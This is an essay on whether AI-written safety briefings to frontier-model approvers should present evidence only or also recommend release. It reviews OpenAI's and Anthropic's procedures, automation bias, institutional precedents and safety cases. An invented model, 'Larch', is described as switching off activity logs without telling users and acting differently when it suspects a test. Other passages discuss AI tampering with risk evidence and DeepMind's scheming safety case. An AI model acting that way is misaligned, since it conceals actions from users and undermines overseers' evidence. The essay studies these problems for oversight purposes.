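# Whether AI-written safety briefings should include a recommended approval decision

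## What a safety briefing is and who acts on it

A safety briefing is a short document that summarizes the safety evidence on an AI model for the approver, the person or body with the authority to let the model go ahead or stop it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, test a new model before they release it and sometimes before they finish training it. Some tests measure what the model could help a malicious user do, such as make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others check for signs that the model might act against its operators' wishes without anyone asking it to. The tests produce far more material than an executive can read, so staff write a summary, and advisers or a committee usually review it before the approver decides.

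AI systems now do a growing share of the testing and analysis, and having them write the briefing too would be a small further step. An AI-written briefing could present only the evidence, or it could also recommend that the approver proceed or halt. Which is better depends a lot on what approvers receive now and what they do with it. Two developers have published their procedures in enough detail to follow.

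### How OpenAI approves a model

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, follows a written procedure called the *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025). It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

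Every model within the framework's scope first goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has set an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached one of the capability thresholds. Staff compile the scores, with any observations that affect how to read them, into a Capabilities Report. This goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts. OpenAI wants the group to judge all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and not rely on the scores alone.

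A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to a safeguard, gives the evidence that the safeguard works, estimates the remaining risk and notes the limits of the information used. The group then has three options, none of which is outright rejection. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a different form of release. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk of severe harm.

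The recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, here meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. Leadership makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. It can reject the group's advice or decide without waiting for it. It also appoints the group's members to one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision afterwards, and the board can reverse it.

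In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion to its year-old Preparedness Framework, explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### How Anthropic approves a model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead centers its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly released models together, plus some that it uses only internally. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and is apparently the latest.

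In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps in the argument, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The two of them judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide what follows for training and release. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves.

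The Risk Report must also contain a "risk-benefit determination", in which the company explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. This puts something close to a verdict in the same document as the evidence. At OpenAI, the two reports contain facts and an estimate of the remaining risk, and a committee adds the recommendation afterwards. An AI could therefore draft both of OpenAI's reports without advising a release, but to complete Anthropic's Risk Report it would have to say whether the risk was worth taking, unless a human wrote that part.

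### An approver who stopped

Safety briefings matter because approvers do not always say yes. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the initial stage of training would move from November to January, or later if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 employees out of the teams that build its models, in addition to dozens it had already reassigned to safety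 and security work.

Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. It therefore did not come from a model failing a test, and a briefing confined to that model's test results might not have pointed to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general stop "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He considers a six-week delay a substantial concession because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News reported that the shares closed 15.9% higher that day, so investors did not seem to mind.

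### What AI systems already do

AI systems already prepare part of the evidence that approvers see. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of having an internal method that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined, and that the method is automated. Anthropic also expects that AI systems might at some point do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments, and recommends that developers then consider whether an AI has tampered with the evidence.

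As far as public documents show, no developer has disclosed that an approver received an AI-written recommendation to release or withhold a model. The closest example is a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Claude Mythos 5 spent 24 minutes checking the draft for misstatements, omissions and excessive redactions. By that account, the AI checked an assessment that people had drafted rather than advising on a release. Because outsiders have no record of AI-written release recommendations to study, the evidence has to come from other settings in which people make decisions with advice from a machine.

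### From a test result to a recommendation

Getting from a test score to a decision takes several steps. The starting point is the raw result, which is how many of the test's tasks the model solved. The next step is the finding, a conclusion about the facts, such as the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that a model has crossed the High threshold for cybersecurity. A finding already takes some judgment, since a low score may mean a weak model or a badly designed test.

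Next comes the risk rating, which puts the overall danger on a scale. Anthropic's scale uses words. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the document, reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" in the previous report to "low" in this one. The rating for automated research and development stayed at "low", but the commentator thinks Anthropic held it with less conviction, partly because its best tests had become too easy to tell the models apart. The same word can therefore cover different degrees of confidence. A rating can also change when the model has not. Constantin reports that Anthropic revised a verdict from its February report after disclosing that filters against bioweapons questions had been off during 133 million exchanges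 with contractors.

People with access to much the same material can disagree about a rating. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR also saw some non-public material. The original version of its review (METR, 2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim. METR could object to the argument in this way without believing that the risk was high.

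The highest level is a recommendation to proceed, halt, or proceed on conditions. To turn a rating into a recommendation, someone has to consider things that no test measures, such as how much risk is acceptable, what the model is good for, and what would be lost by a delay.

Sometimes a rule sets in advance which decision follows from a finding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a commitment in Anthropic's first policy to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. OpenAI has a similar rule for Critical capabilities, which requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Where such a rule applies, anyone who reports the finding has more or less reported the decision, so it makes little difference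 whether the briefing includes a separate recommendation.

Anthropic moved away from its own rule in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. A finding that once triggered a pause is now something the approver considers when weighing risks against benefits. The dispute over AI-written briefings is about this last step, whether an AI should take the approver from "the risk is low" to "release it".

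### One model, three briefings

An invented case shows how much turns on that step. Suppose a developer has trained a model, Larch, and plans to release it in a week. An AI has gone through the test results and written this evidence-only briefing, which reports results, limits and uncertainties and does not tell the approver what to decide:

> Larch solved 116 of 200 network-intrusion tasks, or 58%. With that number of tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 65%. The company treats a model as dangerous at 60%, so the tests do not show whether Larch has reached that threshold. Testers tried only one set of tools with it, and better tools might raise the score. The misuse filter stopped 1,940 of 2,000 harmful requests. Outside attackers spent 300 hours on the filter and found two reliable ways around it. Engineers have closed one, but the other is still open. In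 4 of 1,000 simulated office tasks, Larch switched off an activity log and did not tell the user, compared with 1 of 1,000 for the previous model. In 22% of the runs, Larch wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test, so its behaviour in real use could be different.

A second version of the briefing has the same text and adds a risk rating:

> The overall risk of severe harm from releasing Larch is low, up from very low for the previous model. Most of the increase comes from the open route around the filter.

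A third version has all of that and adds a recommendation:

> Proceed. Release Larch on the planned date, on condition that engineers close the remaining route around the filter within 14 days of release.

The last passage does not follow from the others. Another writer could keep everything about the tests and the rating of "low", but recommend holding Larch back until the engineers had finished. The two writers would agree about the model but disagree about whether up to two weeks with a known hole in the filter is worse than a delay of the same length. An approver who reads the evidence-only briefing has to notice this choice and make it, while one who reads the third version is given a recommendation to accept or reject.

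Either approver can make a false approval, by releasing Larch when it is unsafe, or a false halt, by holding it back when it is safe enough. The two errors may not be equally harmful, and a developer may reasonably accept several false halts to avoid one false approval.

### How a reader can go wrong with advice

Psychologists and computer scientists who study automated advice have names for the ways in which people misuse it, and Larch can illustrate them.

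Anchoring is when the first number or answer a person sees pulls their later judgment toward it, even if they try to judge independently. Suppose an approver would have rated Larch's risk "moderate" from the evidence alone, but the briefing opens with a rating of "low". The approver tries to ignore that rating and reviews the results carefully, but still settles on "low to moderate".

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of searching and checking for oneself. For example, an approver might sign because the briefing recommends release, without opening the attackers' notes, which show that a beginner could use the open route around the filter in five minutes. The same bias can operate when the aid gives no advice on the point that matters. If the AI overlooked a failed test in an appendix, the approver may never look there because the briefing didn't flag it. More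 diligence should help with automation bias but may do much less for anchoring, which can affect even someone who checks everything.

Rubber-stamping means approving what the AI recommends without an examination that could have led to a different decision. Agreement alone does not show rubber-stamping, because an approver who reads the attackers' notes, thinks about the two weeks of exposure and then accepts the recommendation has made a decision.

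Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and it has to be measured against how people do without the AI. Suppose Larch is unsafe. Ten approvers see only the evidence, and three of them release it. Ten others see the same evidence with a mistaken recommendation to proceed, and six release it. About three of those six would probably have made the mistake anyway, so over-reliance accounts for the other three.

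Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right. Suppose the AI correctly recommends halting Larch, but it had also recommended halting the last two models, and both turned out to be harmless. The approver attributes the warning to excessive caution and releases Larch. This is a false approval, the same error that over-reliance produced in the previous case.

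## The case for briefings that present evidence only

People who want AI-written briefings to present only evidence have three reasons. A recommendation contains a choice about risk that belongs to the approver, it changes how the approver reads the rest of the briefing, and it makes the approver less likely to notice when the AI is wrong. Each reason could hold even if the other two were mistaken. Someone could also hold this view while accepting that an AI would recommend the right decision nine times in ten.

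### Accepting a risk is a value judgment

Tests can show an approver roughly how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, but not whether the risk is too great to take. The two writers in the Larch case disagree about whether the risk is too great, and more testing would not resolve their disagreement. An AI that writes "Proceed" has to decide that the risk is acceptable. That decision may come from its training or from a guess at what the company wants, and the approver can't tell which. The company appointed the approver to make this decision, so on this view the AI should leave it to the approver.

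In medical guidelines, a strong recommendation can rest on weak evidence. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for software that guideline panels use, describes a treatment that might help a patient whose life is in danger, though the evidence for it is poor. A panel can still strongly recommend the treatment if the side effects are tolerable and the extra cost is small, because it puts a very high value on even an uncertain chance of survival. Another panel could read the same studies and decline to recommend it because it cares more about sparing dying patients a useless treatment.

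In practice, facts and values are hard to separate. Mahony, in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, describes the "burning embers" diagram that scientists drew for a 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The diagram showed the scientists' estimates of when different impacts would occur as temperatures rose. They wanted governments to use it in judging how much interference with the climate was "dangerous", a term from the UN climate treaty. A reviewer for the US government complained that this came too close to prescribing policy, while other reviewers thought the diagram placed the danger too far off. A risk rating in a safety briefing raises the same problem, since readers can take "low" to mean "low enough". Anyone who wants a strict evidence-only briefing has to decide whether to allow ratings at all.

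The argument is also weaker where a company's rules already tie the decision to a finding, since an AI can then recommend a halt without weighing anything. Supporters of evidence-only briefings can accept that, but they would add that difficult cases reach an approver mostly because the rules do not settle them.

### A stated answer changes how people read

An approver who reads "Proceed" in a briefing will probably check whether proceeding is reasonable. That is easier than working out which decision is best, since several may be reasonable. The approver could find nothing wrong with releasing Larch on the planned date and never seriously consider waiting two weeks.

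Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares two imaginary friends who both have excellent judgment. Bluster always says what you should do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any alternative you suggest, but never tells you what to do. When Miller, a computer scientist, surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That may be weak evidence that Prudence's approach is more useful, because Miller also cites experiments in which people liked the aids that made them think the least.

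Most decision software works like Bluster and recommends an option. Newer systems add an explanation, but Miller argues that it does little to correct a bad recommendation. The explanation usually justifies the system's choice and gives reasons against the other options, so a reader who doubts the recommendation gets no help in building a case for anything else. Miller calls the resulting error fixation, which means looking for evidence for one answer without considering others.

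Miller's alternative is "evaluative AI", a system that supplies evidence about every option and leaves the choice to the person. Miller explains it with a doctor who is examining a mark on a patient's skin:

1. There are seven possible diagnoses. The system removes the unlikely ones and highlights the remaining three, without ranking them.
2. The doctor picks one to explore, such as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.
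3. The system lists the evidence on both sides. The mark's colour, its position on the back, some scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.
4. The doctor can do the same for the other diagnoses, or compare any two of them directly.
5. The doctor decides, using whatever else he or she knows about the patient.

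The evidence-only design follows research on how experts think. They tend to reach a few likely answers by intuition and then test them one at a time. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If approvers think the same way, a useful briefing would help them look for evidence against their own first idea, and an AI's recommendation would interfere by supplying that idea for them.

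The evidence-only briefing on Larch in the previous section was a plain list of results. An evaluative version would sort the same results by the decision they bear on:

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Release on the planned date | Larch scored 58% on the intrusion tasks, just under the 60% threshold. The filter stopped 97% of harmful requests. | The true rate could be as high as 65%, and better tools might raise it. One reliable route around the filter is open. |
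| Release when engineers have closed the route | This removes the only way around the filter that testers know to be open. | Attackers found two routes in 300 hours, so there may be more. The repair would not stop Larch from switching off activity logs. |
| Hold for more tests | More tasks and other tools would help to show whether Larch is above the threshold. | Larch often suspects that it is in a test, so further tests may not reveal how it behaves in real use. Users would wait longer for the model. |

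The table makes it harder to overlook the second option, but it does not show how much two weeks of exposure matters. Miller compares five kinds of decision aid, including evaluative AI, and acknowledges that none of them helps determine what matters to the people affected by a decision.

Miller's paper proposes evaluative AI but reports no trial of it. Miller expects it to take more effort than reading a recommendation, and acknowledges that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) turned the idea into a working tool for skin-cancer images, but *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that evaluative AI did not improve decisions, perhaps partly because participants engaged only superficially with the pros and cons.

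Miller recommends the approach for decisions that are rare and fairly important, made by someone who is accountable for them and has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, similarly describes it as suited to experts in medicine, law and critical infrastructure. Approving a frontier model seems to fit this description well, at least when the approver has time.

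### A check that can fail separately

Companies have a person review the AI's work partly to catch its mistakes, and this works best when the two make different mistakes. If the AI misses one unsafe model in ten, and an approver working separately also misses one in ten, together they miss only one in a hundred. If the approver simply follows the AI, they still miss one in ten. An approver who catches a third of the AI's mistakes is still useful, so supporters overstate the case when they suggest, as they sometimes do, that a human check is worthless without full independence. But the check adds less as the approver's view depends more on the AI's.

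In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026), Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, applies this concern to regulators who use AI to help them review nuclear safety documents. This work resembles model approval more than flying a plane does, because the reviews can take months and the documents are too long and technical for anyone to take in completely. Stein assumes that the AI will sometimes be wrong and asks, "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?"

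Even reviewers with plenty of time may gradually stop looking at the underlying evidence after using a reliable aid for months. An aid that is right 95% of the time may do the most damage after its users have learned that checking is usually a waste of effort. Adding more reviewers may not help, because each can assume that another has checked. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag.

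Stein's main military example is the Patriot missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its operators shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system had classified them as threats, and three people died. The operators had the authority to disagree with the system, but a later analysis attributed the shootdowns to unwarranted trust in its classifications, which training had done too little to discourage.

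Stein proposes that a qualified reviewer form an initial assessment before seeing the AI's output. Because this is expensive, Stein would require it only for findings that matter to safety, and a decision to release a frontier model would presumably count. Stein also wants AI systems to link each finding to its source and state their assumptions prominently. Regulators, in Stein's view, should name the person responsible for each judgment and sometimes plant errors to see whether reviewers find them.

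Stein acknowledges little direct evidence from nuclear regulation, where large-scale use of AI is still limited. The argument relies on evidence from medicine, aviation and defence, and people may behave differently in slower work. An evidence-only briefing also falls short of Stein's standard, because an approver who first learns about Larch from an AI's summary has already seen the AI's output, even if the summary never mentions release. Leaving out "Proceed" removes one strong influence, but the approver may still miss whatever the AI missed. To meet the standard, somebody qualified would have to start from the test results rather than the summary.

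### Institutions that separate assessment from decision

Several institutions already ask the people who assess evidence not to recommend what to do about it, though their rules and reasons differ.

Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which gather and assess the studies on a medical question. *Reporting the review*, a chapter of its handbook (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026), tells review authors not to recommend how anyone should use a treatment in practice. The stated reason is that readers have different settings and circumstances, so a recommendation may not suit them all. Authors must still interpret the evidence as practically and unambiguously as they can. They may also point out what readers might consider, such as how patients value the benefits against the harms, or what resources the treatment needs.

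*Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes a review of compression stockings for long flights. Stockings cut the number of low-risk passengers with a symptomless blood clot from about 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the reviewers have high certainty in that result. Nobody in the nine studies, which covered 2,821 people, died or had a clot reach the lungs. A passenger can understand this evidence and still reasonably decide not to wear stockings.

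**US intelligence.** CIA's *Who we are and what we do* says the agency's employees "do not make policy or policy recommendations", because that is the job of departments such as State and Defense. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets formal standards for all US intelligence agencies. To keep analysis objective, its *Analytic Standards* (2015) forbids analysts to distort or shape an assessment to advocate a policy, though it does not explicitly ban recommendations. An analyst writing in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, told policymakers that it was not an analyst's job to justify their policy positions.

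The same standards require analysts to commit themselves on the facts, so an evidence-only briefing can contain firm findings. Analysts must put a clear main message first, examine plausible alternatives and make difficult judgments even at the risk of being wrong. They must also use set terms for probability, so that "likely" means 55% to 80% and "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. The Larch briefing would fall short because it gives a range and leaves the reader to interpret it. By a rough calculation from the test score alone, there is a little under a 30% chance that Larch is at or above the 60% threshold with the tools that testers tried. An analyst would have to write that this was unlikely, and then explain why better tools could change the answer.

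The separation between analysts and policymakers has critics inside the field. fp21, a foreign-policy think tank, notes that decades of reviews have urged the two groups to work together more closely. Analysts who keep too much distance may answer questions that policymakers aren't asking.

The IPCC's (1998) principles require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", but allow them to discuss facts that bear on particular policies. The IPCC (2010) later described its information as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". One reason for this neutrality is that the IPCC needs governments with conflicting interests to endorse the same account of the science. Mahony explains that several developing countries were unhappy with how the first report mixed science and policy, and did not want climate policy to be worked out mainly in a body with so many members from richer countries.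 In 1990, governments set up a separate committee to negotiate a climate treaty, and the IPCC came to see itself more firmly as a scientific body.

Mahony also records doubts about whether the IPCC has ever been neutral. Critics say that it prescribes policy without meaning to, for example by choosing which ways of cutting emissions to study. Others think that its caution has led it to leave out alarming but uncertain possibilities, such as a very large rise in sea level, that coastal city planners would want to know about. An AI that tried hard to sound neutral could likewise leave out a weak sign of danger.

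Not all of these reasons apply to a safety briefing. Cochrane writes for readers in many different situations, but the AI writes for one approver, whose situation it could know well. The IPCC's reason would matter more if regulators and outside reviewers relied on the same briefing as the company. The intelligence agencies' reason applies best. A writer who has to defend a recommendation may start to explain away awkward results, and an AI might do the same.

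### What if the approver has nobody else to ask?

These institutions can leave out recommendations because somebody else supplies them. The president can ask the Department of State or Defense what to do, and governments can ask their ministries. Doctors can turn to guideline panels, which add clinical expertise and patient values. Cochrane reviews do not systematically include either, as Oettgen, Alper and Kunnamo point out in *From systematic review to systematically-derived recommendation*. Many of these readers also have months to decide. An AI company's chief executive might have one evening and no independent adviser, and a briefing without a recommendation could then leave them to do the hardest step alone.

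Research on emergency medicine gives this objection some support. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians treating simulated trauma patients made better decisions when AI gave them both information and a recommendation than when they had no AI. Information alone brought no clear improvement over having no AI, but the two kinds of help did not differ significantly.

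Defenders of evidence-only briefings can fairly argue that approvers usually have time to weigh the evidence themselves, because a company can usually postpone a release, unlike a trauma team treating a haemorrhage. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks even though no failed test required it to. A briefing without a recommendation can also be short. Cochrane's summary tables cover at most seven outcomes and give a certainty rating for each, and the evidence on Larch fitted into one paragraph. Weighing the options takes longer, but approvers who skip it to save an evening are not doing their job.

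How easily human advisers can replace an AI recommendation depends on the company. OpenAI already has a committee whose members can recommend a decision to its leadership, and Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer. Both companies could limit the AI's briefing to evidence and have people give the advice. These advisers would be a much better safeguard if some of them read the test results before the AI's briefing. A smaller developer with no such committee would need to find a human adviser or accept that its approver will decide alone.

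The case for evidence-only briefings is weakest in a real emergency, such as deciding whether to withdraw a model that attackers are already using. Miller concedes that Bluster can be useful when time is limited, and nobody would want to spend the time available working through the evidence for and against every option.

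## The case for briefings that recommend a decision

Supporters want briefings to include a recommendation even when the decision isn't urgent. Without one, they argue, the approver has to repeat much of the analyst's work, and nobody else can see how the evidence led to the decision. A recommendation can also turn out to be right or wrong, so a company could learn over time how good the AI's advice is. And when a company badly wants to release a model, a written recommendation to halt is harder to disregard than an uncertain test result.

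### Saving the approver from repeating the analysis

The AI goes through thousands of test results and the attackers' notes to brief an approver on Larch. The approver sees a paragraph of results and has to work out what they mean together, knowing much less than the AI. If the AI has already compared the options but withholds its answer, the approver has to repeat the comparison, probably less thoroughly.

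During the Second World War, the US Army had a doctrine that staff officers should recommend decisions to their chiefs. In *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work*, Colonel Lerch (1942) told officers to study a problem until they had found the single best action, then present it in a form that needed only the chief's signature. Lerch warned that the harder the problem is, the more tempted officers are to ask the chief what to do. An evidence-only briefing similarly leaves the hardest step, deciding what to do, to the busiest person.

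In Lerch's strong version of the idea, the chief "merely approves or disapproves", usually based on one document with no comment attached. An approver who worked this way could easily rubber-stamp recommendations.

The U.S. Army's *FM 6-0* (2014), a manual for commanders and their staffs, distinguishes information briefings from decision briefings. An information briefing presents facts without conclusions or recommendations and does not lead to a decision. A decision briefing starts with the problem and the recommendation, then covers the facts on both sides, the assumptions and the other options. If the commander still hasn't decided by the end, the briefer asks, "Sir/Ma'am, what is your decision?" By this standard, an approver should get a decision briefing, because they must decide whether to approve.

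The manual also protects the commander from a one-sided case. A staff study, the long written version, must include the facts that do not support its recommendation. Officers who disagree can write a "nonconcurrence", which the commander receives with the author's reply. The form at the end has spaces for approval, disapproval and "see me". The Army has since published a new edition and moved key planning material into a separate manual, according to the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*.

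A recommendation saves less time the more of it the approver checks, and very little if they check everything. But a good recommendation also shows the approver what to check first. The Larch recommendation depends mainly on how dangerous the open route around the filter is and how long the repair will take, so an approver with one evening could spend it on those two questions.

### Giving critics something to attack

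Opponents object that a recommendation hides a choice about how much risk to accept. Supporters reply that somebody has to make it anyway, and that an approver who reads an evidence-only briefing and writes "approved" may leave no record of that choice.

Medical guideline panels have a method for writing the choice down, called GRADE. More than 100 organisations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization, according to an article in the *United European Gastroenterology Journal*. A panel first rates how certain the evidence is for each outcome that matters. It then weighs the benefits against the harms and burdens, taking into account what patients value and the smallest change they would care about. It may also consider cost, feasibility and fairness. The resulting recommendation is either for or against an option, and either strong or conditional.

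*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) explains that panels state the values behind their recommendation and generally make a strong one only if the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate. According to the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*, which deals with failing lung transplants, almost all informed patients would follow a strong recommendation. Most would follow a conditional one, but a substantial number would not.

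An AI that followed this method could replace the bare "Proceed" on Larch with something more useful:

> This briefing conditionally recommends releasing Larch on the planned date and closing the remaining route around the filter within 14 days. Certainty is low because testers tried only one set of tools and Larch often suspected it was being tested. The recommendation treats two weeks with a known route around the filter as less harmful than a two-week delay. An approver who disagrees should wait for the repair.

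This version states the value judgment openly and tells the approver how to reject it, but it also leaves the approver with more to do. *Personalised decision-making in hepatocellular carcinoma*, a review of liver cancer care, notes that most GRADE recommendations are conditional. Most recommendations on close decisions about AI models would probably be conditional too.

Engineers in dangerous industries go further and write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes it for AI models and describes three stages: the developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and then it goes to the people who decide. The paper stresses that a collection of relevant information is not a safety case. The writer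 must start by assuming the system is unsafe and explain why the evidence is enough to reject that assumption. In the paper's example, the developer must show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A critic can dispute that number, the evidence for it, or the reasoning that connects them.

A safety case is more than a finding, because "safe enough" includes a judgment about acceptable risk. But it is not a recommendation to release, since an approver could accept the whole argument and still prefer to wait for some other reason.

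In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praise the unusual clarity of its argument, which helped them find its weak points.

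One weak point was the claim about stealth, which the reviewers challenged by citing two accidents in which nobody had hidden anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers count as severe. The CrowdStrike crash suggests that a model with access to the right system could do severe harm without stealth.

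The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case was meant to support the release of Gemini 2.5 or was a research exercise. They recommend that reviewers of any safety case ask for its purpose and the decisions it is meant to support, because evidence that is good enough for a research paper may be far too weak for a release. They judged this case by the stricter standard and found important gaps. An evidence-only briefing that never mentions a decision could cause the same confusion.

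Safety cases have critics too. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided. They also cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases is bad for developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

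A clear argument also does little good unless somebody challenges it. The Gemini review took about four person-months, and an approver reading alone the night before a release will not do anything comparable. A company could also get much of the same benefit without an AI-written argument by requiring approvers to write down their own reasons and show them to a reviewer.

### Keeping score

Unlike an evidence-only briefing, one that recommends a decision can be wrong about the decision as well as the numbers. After a decision briefing, the U.S. Army has the briefer write a memorandum that records each recommendation and whether the commander approved, rejected or changed it. A company that kept such records for an AI might discover after a few years that the AI had recommended too many halts, or that it had never recommended one.

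Unfortunately, it would be hard to tell whether the AI's recommendations were right. If the company holds a model back, nobody finds out what would have happened after a release. If it releases the model and nothing goes wrong, it may just have been lucky. Suppose an AI recommends ten releases, each with a 5% chance of disaster, which is far more risk than any company should take. All ten would still have about a 60% chance of going well (0.95^10), and the AI would then have a perfect record. Developers also replace their models often, so much of the record may come from an older version.

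A company could score the AI more accurately by testing it on cases with known answers, such as models that researchers have deliberately made unsafe. It could also score predictions that can be checked soon, such as a prediction that outsiders will find no new route around Larch's filter within a month. But an evidence-only briefing can also contain such predictions, and a company could score the AI's recommendations for years without showing them to approvers. The ability to score the AI is therefore a good reason to have it write recommendations, but a weaker reason to put them in the briefing.

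### Making a halt costly to override

Barrett and colleagues note that AI developers are under "intense commercial pressure" to release products. An approver under that pressure can read uncertain evidence in whatever way suits them. For example, someone who wants to release Larch can truthfully say that it scored below the danger threshold and leave out the margin of error.

If the briefing recommends halting, the approver can still release Larch, but only by rejecting written advice that directors, regulators or a court may later read. That may make an impatient approver reconsider, but it probably won't stop one who has a good reason to proceed. For the same reason, approvers will be very glad of a recommendation to proceed, which helps protect them from blame even if they read no further. This argument therefore supports recommendations to halt much more strongly than recommendations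 in general.

The space shuttle Challenger launch shows how much force a written objection can have, and how people got around one. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reconstructed the night before the launch from the testimony of those involved.

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F (−3°C). Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints against hot gas. On the coldest launch so far, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and engineers had afterwards found soot beyond the first seal. They feared that colder, stiffer rings would not seal in time.

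They raised this with NASA in a conference call at 5:45 pm. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of shuttle projects at NASA's Marshall center, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard the same call and thought Thiokol was only raising questions.

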